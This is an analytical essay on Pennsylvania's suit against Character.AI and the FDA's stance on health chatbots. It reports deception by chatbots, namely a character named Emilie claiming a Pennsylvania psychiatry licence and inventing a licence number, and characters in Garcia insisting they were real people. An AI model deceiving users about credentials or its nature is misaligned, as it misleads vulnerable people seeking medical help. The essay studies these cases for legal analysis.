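The Pennsylvania Medical Society welcomed the suit. In *PAMED Supports Commonwealth Lawsuit to Protect Patients from Misleading AI Medical Bots* (2026), it commended the governor and said it would watch for "scope creep", doctors' term for others taking over work that doctors regard as theirs. The society therefore has a professional interest in the case as well as a concern for patients.

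Gardner and Singer had predicted something like this in March. They expected licensed professionals to call for limits on AI in the name of patient safety, and they partly blame licensing laws for the shortage of primary care that sends people to chatbots. They note that about 92 million Americans live in areas with too few primary care providers. The R Street Institute's *Overcoming Paternalistic Barriers to Personalized Medicine in the AI Age* makes a related complaint about state chatbot laws, including Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

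Neither think tank was writing about Pennsylvania's suit, and no prominent critic seems to have called the suit symbolic or harmful to access. The access argument is weak against an order that only stops chatbots from claiming licences, because users could still ask the same questions and get the same information. It would be much stronger if boards acted against chatbots that give useful advice and disclose that they are AI.

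In *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026), Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, hoped the lawsuit would be "the first in a long line of actions". The federation had been pressing for enforcement since June 2025, when it led a coalition that filed a complaint about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The complaint alleged that some of these characters gave out fabricated licence numbers. The coalition sent it to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C.

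### One board action by December

As of early December 2026, Pennsylvania's was still the only publicly reported action by a medical or psychology board against a chatbot maker. This count does not include nursing boards or any warnings that boards may have sent privately.

The California Board of Psychology has come closest to a second action, with an advisory saying it might use cease-and-desist letters and citations when someone misrepresents AI as a professional. No case under the advisory has come to light. Cooley reported that the Federation of State Medical Boards formed a group in May to draft model guidelines on AI tools in medical practice.

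So the predicted wave of board actions has not happened. This is only weak evidence against the forecasts of Troutman Pepper Locke and Jordan Cohen, which depended on Pennsylvania winning, because the case has not been decided. Other boards, many of them run by volunteers, may sensibly prefer to let Pennsylvania pay for the test case. But the lack of a precedent probably isn't the only reason they haven't acted. Mental-health boards across the country received the coalition's complaint eleven months before Pennsylvania sued, and none is publicly known to have taken a chatbot maker to court over it.

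Legislatures moved faster. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" may be too strong for some of these states' laws, since Athni describes Tennessee's SB 1580 as forbidding AI systems from posing as mental-health professionals.

Private plaintiffs have also alleged unlicensed practice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one such suit, and CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another, under California law. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a third, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule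 for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Because their allegation concerns what the chatbot did, regardless of what it called itself, a private suit may bring the harder question of whether a chatbot can practise medicine without claiming to be licensed to court before any medical board does.

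## Whether a medical licensing law can reach a chatbot

Character Technologies can raise four main objections: that the Medical Practice Act does not cover what it does, that its characters are plainly fictional, that Section 230 shields it, and that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce. No reported ruling in the Pennsylvania case addresses any of them. Each objection is stronger against some of what the character Emilie told the state's investigator, William King, than against the rest, so the board could win an order against some of the character's statements and have no power over others.

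### Whether the company is a "person" that practises

The Act forbids any "person" to practise medicine without a licence. Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes define that word to include corporations, unless the context shows otherwise. The context may help the company a little, because the injunction section requires a court to stop an offender until "he has been duly licensed", and a corporation cannot qualify for a medical licence. But a court is unlikely to read the Act as covering only human beings, because the owner of a clinic staffed by impostors could then avoid an injunction by forming a company.

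It is harder to decide whether Emilie's conduct counts as the company's. A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot break the licensing law itself, so the board must show that the chatbot's words were the company's. Character Technologies can fairly argue that it never claimed to be a psychiatrist.

Suppose a company ran a telephone line on which actors played characters invented by customers. One customer writes "you are a psychiatrist", and when a caller asks for a licence number, the actor makes one up. The company could plausibly blame the customer for the role, but it would have much more trouble blaming the customer for the number, which its own actor invented while working on its line. Character.AI's model is in roughly the actor's position, except that it has no intentions a court could examine.

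Delaware bars a "nonhuman entity" from practising medicine or being licensed to do so, as Cooley's *AI Chatbots' Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) explains. Character Technologies could cite that law as a sign that ordinary licensing statutes cover only people and their companies. Delaware's wording makes it clearer that the conduct is illegal, but a court there would still have to address its order to a company, because a program cannot appear in court or pay a fine.

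### Holding out is the stronger theory

The board could try to prove that the company practised medicine or that it held itself out as authorised to do so. The second is much easier. Cooley thinks the bar "appears low" and that Emilie's title, its account of medical school or its licence number could each serve as evidence on its own.

The wording of the remedy is a weak point in the theory. Section 422.10 forbids four kinds of conduct, only one of which is practising medicine. Section 422.38, which lets courts issue injunctions, covers the "unlawful practice" of medicine and does not mention holding forth. The company could therefore argue that using a false title is illegal but that the board cannot get an injunction against it. The board argues in the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition that section 422.10 defines unauthorised practice, so all four kinds of conduct count. The section's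 heading, "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery", supports the board. So does the ban in section 422.38 on any "attempt to offer to practice", because Emilie claimed to have a licence and asked whether King wanted to book an assessment.

To show that the company actually practised medicine, the board would have to rely on the Act's definition, which is extremely broad. Cooley quotes it as an art and science whose objectives are "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". Read literally, this would cover a running coach or the author of a diet book. A court would have to narrow it, probably to something like judging a particular person's condition and recommending what to do about it. Emilie's short exchange with King probably doesn't meet that narrower definition. The board could more easily show the practice of medicine if a chatbot assessed a patient and recommended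 a drug but never called itself a doctor, though it would then no longer have a holding-out case.

American courts have more experience with software that practises law. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a website that sold help with bankruptcy filings. Customers typed in their debts and property, and the software chose which legal exemptions to claim and filled in the forms. The owner argued that he had only supplied a program for customers to use, but the court upheld a finding that he had practised law without a licence.

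*Reynoso* is useful to the board because the court treated the software's choices as the owner's. It does less to prove that Emilie practised medicine, because the bankruptcy program completed the legal work and Emilie did not complete any comparable medical work. The website had also advertised its program as an expert in bankruptcy law, whereas Character.AI advertises entertainment. The court limited its decision to the facts of the case and left open whether software alone could amount to practice. The precedent fits a dedicated health app better, especially one that promises expertise, records a patient's symptoms and returns a treatment plan. A Pennsylvania court also need not follow *Reynoso*, which is a federal decision about California's rules for lawyers.

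### The label that says "fiction"

As part of its fiction defence, Character.AI can also argue that holding oneself out as a doctor means making a claim about the real world, and that a character in a story makes no such claim. This argument does not depend on whether users relied on Emilie.

That is a good answer to the title alone, but it is less convincing for what came later, because King asked about Pennsylvania, where he really was, and received a number that looked like a real state record. The National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) frames the issue as whether a character can cross from role-play into conduct that the state regulates as medicine. It suggests disclaimers may not be enough for a product whose bots claim credentials, offer assessments or give fake licence numbers to people looking for health guidance.

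The company could reply that King never stepped outside the role-play to ask whether the licence was real, and the petition does not report that King did. Asking would have been a better test, since someone who asks that question wants a factual answer. In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother who sued alleged that many characters failed even this test, insisting they were real people when users asked. In May 2025 the judge let her deceptive-practices claim proceed, although she had not alleged that her son believed any of the therapist characters held a licence.

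King's question does not give the company an entrapment defence, because that defence applies to criminal charges and this is a civil suit. Regulators also often pose as customers, because they could hardly test a business otherwise. King's result did not depend on his particular wording, since White got similar answers elsewhere after giving doctor characters hypothetical symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. But the fact that King had to ask makes it harder to judge how much harm the platform does, because nobody knows how many ordinary users ask the same question. The board's best evidence against the company itself is the licence number that the company's own model produced, and King had to ask for it.

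Disclaimers can even hurt the company that posts them. Cooley warns that a regulator may use one to show that the company knew the law, and recommends enforcing limits in the model itself. A New York bill that passed the state Senate on 26 May would, according to Dechert, stop chatbot operators from escaping liability under it by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The Pennsylvania Act has no such clause, so the court will have to decide how much the fiction notices count.

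### Section 230 and the model's own words

Congress enacted Section 230 in 1996, when the typical problem was defamatory posts by a website's users. Under its central sentence, quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Meta. The statute also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could defeat a medical board's case as well as a private plaintiff's.

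Courts usually ask whether the defendant runs an online service, whether the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content, and whether someone else provided that content. Character Technologies runs an online service. The board also seems to treat the company as the speaker, because it argues that the company held itself out as a doctor through Emilie's words. So the defence probably depends on who provided those words.

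Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports a recent ruling that applied this language to LiveRamp, a data company, and denied it protection because it had helped to create the dossiers sold on its marketplace. The words "in part" are bad for Character.AI, because a company that shares responsibility for a sentence is a content provider even if a user started the conversation. Goldman objects to the looser suggestion in such rulings that a service loses protection merely by "shaping" content. The objection has some merit, because nearly every platform shapes what its users post.

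Under this test, Section 230 probably protects the company for displaying Emilie's description, "Doctor of psychiatry", if a user wrote it. The company's position is weaker on the claim to hold a Pennsylvania licence and on the licence number because, as far as the petition shows, the model made up both. If the character's creator turns out to have put the number into Emilie's instructions, the company's position would be much better.

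The company's best argument is that its model is a neutral tool, which played a psychiatrist because a user asked for one, as it would have played any other character. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have tended to interpret Section 230 as broadly as possible, and that some have excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". However, that idea was developed for algorithms that rank and recommend other people's posts, not ones that write the content themselves.

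Most published opinion goes against Character.AI on Section 230. Jordan Cohen, the Akerman lawyer, expected the company to raise the defense but told TechTarget that courts might hesitate to apply it, because developers fine-tune their models and write standing instructions that limit the models' output. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a 2024 article in a Harvard law and technology journal, predicted that courts would refuse protection to AI systems that materially contribute to content. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, saying that AI now generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. His remark was not a ruling, but he may one day vote on the question.

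*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) discusses the most recent rulings, two March 2026 decisions about advertisements in cases involving Meta. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defence because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified the ads. The court later dismissed *Bouck* anyway, on the ground that federal securities law displaced the case.

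Neither decision concerned a chatbot's answers, and no reported ruling seems to have settled whether Section 230 covers those. The two cases suggest where courts might draw the line. Emilie's licence number resembles the AI-written ad copy in *Bouck*. The list of characters that King got by searching for "psychiatry" looks more like the amplification in *Suddeth*, because the platform was finding and displaying what users had written. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises a July article that describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the shield in generative AI cases, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal. A company that loses at that stage can still win later, but only after going through the expensive part of the lawsuit.

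### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The free-speech objection depends first on whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output, a question courts have barely addressed. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself at 14. She blamed his conversations with Character.AI's characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech and that its users had a right to receive it.

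In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, even though the chatbot had none of its own. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway asked how they were alike, and in particular whether words that a language model strings together express anybody's ideas. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice of its own when it leaves that choice to an AI.

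FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech organisation, calls this analysis "cursory". The criticism is fair in one respect, because Conway had already accepted that listeners have rights, and a person who reads an accurate answer about depression learns the same thing whether a doctor or a model wrote it. But she left open whether chatbot output is protected, although some accounts of the case imply she ruled that it is not.

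No higher court reviewed the decision. FIRE notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view, which a Pennsylvania court need not follow. If courts decide that chatbot output isn't speech, states could regulate even accurate medical advice from a chatbot without a First Amendment problem. The rest of the argument assumes that at least some chatbot output is speech.

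### Professional advice after *Chiles*

Many courts long treated a professional's advice as conduct that states could license, like surgery or plumbing. The Supreme Court cast doubt on this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered crisis pregnancy clinics to make certain statements to their clients, and it defended the law as a regulation of "professional speech". The Court refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It allowed lighter review when a law requires the disclosure of plain facts in commercial speech, or when a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally.

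Ronald Hines, a retired Texas vet, advised pet owners by email and telephone. Texas required vets to examine an animal in person first, and its licensing board disciplined him. In *Hines v. Pardo* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas held that the rule, as applied to Hines, regulated his speech and that the state had not justified it even under intermediate scrutiny. Hines only exchanged messages about an animal's health, which is close to what a medical chatbot does, except that he was a qualified vet.

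In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who had challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles used only conversation in her therapy. The Court held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let her help a client accept a gay identity but not try to change it. It therefore found that the lower courts had reviewed the law too leniently and sent the case back.

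Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected Colorado's argument that therapy is conduct and wrote that "the First Amendment is no word game". A state can regulate speech as part of conduct if the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or if the law applies regardless of what the speech communicates, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado's law met neither condition. A post on the blog Notice & Comment argues that *Chiles* extended *NIFLA*, because the earlier case had not involved a profession that works by talking.

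This is a serious problem for the theory that a chatbot practises medicine. A chatbot that discusses symptoms produces only words, and calling them "diagnosis" or "treatment" no longer settles the matter. The board also cannot easily argue that the words are part of some other unlawful act, because the advice is unlawful only if the licensing law validly forbids it. A system that sent a prescription to a pharmacy would be different, because sending the prescription has an effect beyond what the system tells the patient.

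The board can still point to the majority's statement that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, which fairly describes the Medical Practice Act. The Act bars unlicensed people from practising whatever their opinions on depression or sertraline, so it doesn't favour one side of a medical debate. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that singled out a subject but not a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that such rules for doctors' and counsellors' offices might not need the strictest review. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states much more room to regulate treatment, spoken or otherwise.

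Pennsylvania's board can get an injunction under the Act without showing that anybody was hurt, which is convenient for the board but could become a weakness here. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, which also penalise what professionals tell their patients. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a malpractice plaintiff has to prove an injury, and that such demanding requirements leave breathing room for protected speech. Acting without proof of injury seems reasonable when a chatbot falsely claims to hold a licence. It would be much harder to defend if the board wanted to stop a chatbot from giving correct advice.

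Companies have already cited *Chiles* to challenge other technology laws. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes how RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, used the decision against a New York law on pricing algorithms. New York replied that the software's recommendations are part of illegal price-fixing, whereas a counsellor's conversations are generally lawful. The judge had not ruled by July. In April xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, made a similar challenge to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed the disputed provisions the following month. Graves and colleagues think courts may confine *Chiles* to its facts. None of their examples involves a medical licensing law, but a chatbot company facing a medical board would have good reason to try the argument.

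### A false licence number and accurate advice

A false licence number does not lose First Amendment protection simply because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The government pointed to old laws against fraud and defamation as evidence of a general power to punish false statements, but the Court declined to infer one. The state can still punish fraud, but it usually has to show something more than falsity, such as an attempt to obtain money or some other benefit.

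Emilie's licence number is closer to fraud than to the boast in *Alvarez*. A man who falsely claims a medal at a public meeting mainly wants admiration, while a false medical licence gives a worried person a reason to describe symptoms and follow advice. The main opinion in *Alvarez* also treated laws against impersonating government officers as legitimate, and a fake state licence similarly exploits the state's authority. The comparison isn't exact, because King paid nothing for his account and the model had no plan to cheat him. The board would have to argue that a user's trust, and the business it brings, is enough of a benefit to the company.

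A ban on false licence claims also restricts very little. Emilie could still have discussed depression, and users would have lost only the false claim. Officials can check records to see whether PS306189 is a valid licence number, so they don't have to judge a disputed medical opinion.

Accurate advice is different in nearly all these respects. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that sertraline is a common treatment for depression and can take several weeks to work. Both statements are true, and a person who can't afford a doctor may badly need them. If the board forbade the chatbot to say this, it would be suppressing useful information because of its subject, and it would have to explain why the same words are lawful in a library book. The board could reasonably answer that the chatbot applies the information to a person it cannot examine and may get wrong. But *Hines* shows that a court may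 require evidence of harm before accepting that explanation.

Fiction complicates even the easy case. A novelist may give an imaginary psychiatrist a false licence number, and no board could object. A murder mystery on Character.AI in which a fake doctor shows a detective a fake licence is presumably protected too. The state can forbid a false claim only if a user could reasonably take it as true of the real world. An order that ignored this distinction would be open to challenge, even if it seemed sensible when applied to Emilie.

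### What an injunction could safely forbid

The Shapiro Administration announced that it wanted a court to stop companion bots "from posing as licensed professionals and providing medical advice". Posing as a licensed professional is legally very different from providing medical advice, but neither the announcement nor the petition separates the two. A judge would need to be more exact, because a defendant must be able to tell what an order requires and because the two parts carry different risks.

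The safest order would bar Character.AI from telling users in Pennsylvania, through its model, that a character really holds a medical licence, or from giving them a licence number as proof. It could also bar the company's characters from offering a real assessment on the strength of such a licence. This order would rest on the board's stronger statutory theory, and Section 230 would be less of an obstacle because the company's own model produced the words. It would also resemble the fraud and impersonation laws that courts have long accepted. The judge could go a little further and require the system to answer truthfully when a user asks whether a character is a real doctor. *NIFLA* leaves room for compulsory disclosure of plain facts in commercial speech, although the company might dispute whether a role-play conversation is commercial.

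An order to remove every character that a user has described as a doctor would be legally riskier. The company could defend the descriptions under Section 230 and the fiction under the First Amendment, and many of these characters may never have claimed to hold a licence. A buyer of the platform could agree to remove them, as the attorneys general have asked, without a court having to decide whether it could order their removal.

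A general ban on medical advice would be the hardest order to defend. The board would have to prove that a company can practise medicine through a chatbot, under a definition so broad that it nearly covers diet books, and then justify restricting speech that may be true. After *Chiles*, it could not count on lenient review. The judge could avoid these problems by limiting the order to false credentials. Emilie could then keep discussing depression with anyone who asked, as long as it stopped claiming to be licensed in Pennsylvania.

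## What the FDA has and has not done about consumer chatbots

Under federal law, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends for it, and hardly on whether it claims to hold a licence. A court order against false credentials would therefore not settle whether software that discusses depression with users is a medical device. The FDA has not given a clear public answer to that question for role-play characters or for general assistants such as ChatGPT.

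### How software becomes a medical device

The statutory definition of a device, in 21 U.S.C. 321(h), covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as well as products intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA's guidance document *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the definition. It does not depend on whether the product works, costs money or has a medical-sounding name.

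The FDA's rule on intended use (21 CFR 801.4) lets the agency look beyond a company's own account of its product, as with the Baltimore app. Cooley cites a 1992 decision about latex surgeons' gloves, in which a federal court held that a manufacturer could not avoid the definition of a device just by saying it did not intend to sell one.

A company's knowledge of how people use its product is weaker evidence of intent. Under the same rule, the maker of an authorised device does not intend a new use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. That protection doesn't cover a chatbot the FDA has never reviewed, but the reasoning is sensible. OpenAI surely knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, just as search engine companies have always known what people search for. The FDA would have a better case against a company that trained its model for such questions, built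 a health section around them and advertised the result.

If the maker intends the product for a medical purpose, it is a device unless an exclusion applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some clinical decision support and wellness software.

### Why software for patients misses the decision support exemption

Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out four conditions that software must meet to qualify for the clinical decision support exemption:

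- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of measurements from a sensor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

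A chatbot that only exchanges text can often meet the conditions on images and medical information. But one that talks to a patient fails the other two, even if every answer is correct and comes with references, because no professional receives the recommendation or reviews its basis. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software intended for patients or caregivers.

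The reason for the distinction is *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A doctor who reads "consider sertraline" can check it against an examination and a medical history, which the Baltimore woman in the earlier example cannot do. Doctors are prone to automation bias too, especially when they have no time to think, so the FDA still regulates some software that helps professionals make urgent decisions.

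In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software for health professionals. It still considers software that gives a single, specific recommendation to fail the exemption, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The policy does not cover a chatbot that gives the same recommendation directly to the patient, which could need FDA permission even if it uses the same language model.

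### Wellness, and the limits of the word

Congress also excluded software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", but only if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA goes further and exercises enforcement discretion over low-risk products that connect a healthy lifestyle with a chronic illness. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes the two categories. Software that promotes general health is not a device, while software that links healthy habits to a lower risk of a disease such as diabetes may be a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements. The difference matters because the agency can reverse its own policy but not an act of Congress.

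The line between wellness and treatment can depend on a few words. In the FDA's examples, an app that tracks sleep and exercise can claim that this tracking "may help living well with anxiety", but the wellness policy no longer applies if its maker claims that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder". A wellness product can also suggest that the user see a health professional, as long as it does not name a disease, call a result abnormal or recommend a treatment. The FDA seems to have written this allowance mainly for wearable sensors, but a chatbot that answers "this looks like depression" would violate the same conditions.

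### Emilie, a chest pain and a depression app

The FDA would have a harder case against Emilie than Pennsylvania's medical board does. Neither exclusion covers the character's offer to assess a "patient" for medication, because Emilie was not advising a professional or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. But Character.AI needs an exclusion only if Emilie has a medical purpose. To establish that, the FDA would have to show that the company, and not just the user who may have created Emilie, intended a tool for diagnosis or treatment. The board can show that Emilie held itself out as a doctor without proving any medical purpose.

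Suppose a 60-year-old man asks a general assistant about chest pressure that has lasted twenty minutes and is spreading to his left arm. The assistant replies that this could be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance. This reply also falls outside both exclusions. It names a disease and urges him to act, so the wellness exclusion doesn't apply. The FDA regards software that checks patients' test results for possible heart attacks as a device even when professionals use it, partly because the decision is so urgent.

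Whether the assistant is a device still depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company that offers a general-purpose tool can argue that it never intended the tool to detect heart attacks. That argument gets weaker as companies build products specifically for health. OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 and said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA could accept that description or disregard it, as it can with any other disclaimer.

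The assistant gave the man the best possible answer, which is also the one that looks most like a medical device's output. A vaguer reply, about how chest discomfort has many causes, would be safer for the company but would put him in more danger. A sensible policy would not punish the company for giving the better answer.

The third product, an app sold to treat depression, is a medical device, and no exclusion covers apps that treat patients directly. The FDA already has rules for digital therapies that do not use AI and that patients use alongside their usual care. Those rules require software validation, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

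A chatbot's maker could try to avoid FDA regulation by advertising help with stress instead of depression. Slingshot AI's app Ash, for instance, supports people with stress and relationship problems, and the company's psychologist told the FDA's advisers that such wellness products could remain low-risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, told the same meeting that the distinction was flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She is right that a user's condition can change even if the advertising doesn't. The FDA can still look beyond the advertising to what an app does, if it is willing to.

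### The warning to WHOOP

In July 2025 the FDA showed that it was willing to act against a consumer product when it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband. The letter concerned a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure and had no FDA clearance or approval. The FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, and that a wrong reading could have serious consequences. WHOOP disputed the agency's view, saying the feature was for wellness.

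The FDA based the letter on what the feature did, despite the company's label. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that responds to a description of someone's symptoms by naming depression seems at least as diagnostic as a wristband that displays two numbers. The FDA did not need a new statute or a special policy on wristbands to send the letter, so the lack of a special policy on chatbots doesn't fully explain why it has sent no similar letter to a chatbot company.

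But the agency soon moved towards WHOOP's position. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes how the January guidance extended enforcement discretion to non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if their makers keep to wellness uses. One of the FDA's examples, a wrist-worn product that tracks activity and recovery and reports blood pressure from an optical sensor, is very close to what WHOOP sells. The maker must validate the blood pressure values and not imply a medical use.

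WHOOP's case is good evidence that the FDA could act against a consumer product sold as wellness. But six months after the warning, the agency had rewritten its policy in a way that would probably permit much of what it had objected to, so the case is weak evidence that the FDA is now looking for other such products.

### What the FDA's advisers heard in November 2025

The FDA held its fullest public discussion of therapy chatbots on 6 November 2025, at a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice does not bind the agency. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools from the discussion. The meeting was about products intended to diagnose or treat mental illness, which left out most of the chatbots people were using.

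Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. Payne reported that the total had reached 1,430 by May 2026. In September, MedTech Dive reported that still no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way for any condition.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot, built on a large language model and prescribed to adults who had major depression and were not in therapy. The members thought it could give people earlier access to care, especially in rural areas, but worried that it might miss cues a human therapist would catch. They wanted a doctor to examine each patient before prescribing it, and they doubted that trials should rely on comparisons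 with people on a waiting list.

The FDA then asked what would change if the chatbot were available without a prescription. The committee judged this much riskier and was willing to consider it only for people with an existing diagnosis and mild symptoms. It thought the risk would be higher still if the chatbot diagnosed depression by itself, and highest if it covered several conditions. Diagnosing depression accurately involves ruling out other illnesses, judging its severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which the committee said AI systems of the time could not do reliably. Models have improved a great deal since, but they would still need the trials the committee wanted.

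Speakers disagreed about the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomised trial in which his team's chatbot, Therabot, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment. Trainum's statement seems too strong given that trial, but Jacobson's team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial is much weaker evidence about chatbots that nobody monitors.

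The FDA also heard about the problem almost six months before Pennsylvania's medical board sued over it. Two academics, Drs Agnew and Ong, told the committee that many general chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed therapists, and urged the agency to act on deceptive therapeutic claims. The agency may have had good reasons to leave the matter to others.

### Looser guidance in January 2026

Two months later, on 6 January 2026, the FDA published its revised policies on wellness and decision support. The agency's stated aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, 2026). Critics of the 2022 decision support guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from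 FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) called it a significant shift and noted that the next day the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* said the FDA had become more flexible but had not revised its policies wholesale. Sheppard Mullin's view is more accurate for wearables and doctors' software, but Honigman's is more accurate for chatbots that advise patients, because the exemption still covers only software for professionals.

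Officials' public statements were more relaxed than the guidance. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox Business that companies could offer software that simply provided information without FDA regulation. It is not obvious what counts as simply providing information. An article about heart attacks clearly does. The assistant that told a man his own symptoms could be a heart attack also provided information, but it did something like triage as well. A company could reasonably find Makary's remark reassuring, but it could not safely treat a television interview as a legal exemption.

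### A discussion paper in August, and no policy by December

In August, three months after Becker found neither enforcement nor specific guidance from the FDA, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper did not address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

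*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) centres on a grid for judging risk. One axis ranks the software's autonomy, from giving information, through directing someone's action and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The other ranks the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. The assistant that told a man to call an ambulance would rank high on harm, because a mistake could kill him, and lower on autonomy, because it was directing his action.

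But the grid applies only to devices, and the paper does not settle which chatbots are devices. Covington points out that the paper also does not explain how much evidence a company would need for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to existing device risk classes. A company could work out that its chatbot was fairly risky and still not know whether it needed the FDA's permission to sell it.

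The FDA was clearer about who would have to evaluate a device. It would expect the maker of the finished device to do so, even if another company had built the underlying model. A start-up that built a depression app on another company's model, for example, could not simply rely on that company's reputation. The model's developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to refer to.

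The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product went on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit software that changes every few weeks. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, and says the device centre has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

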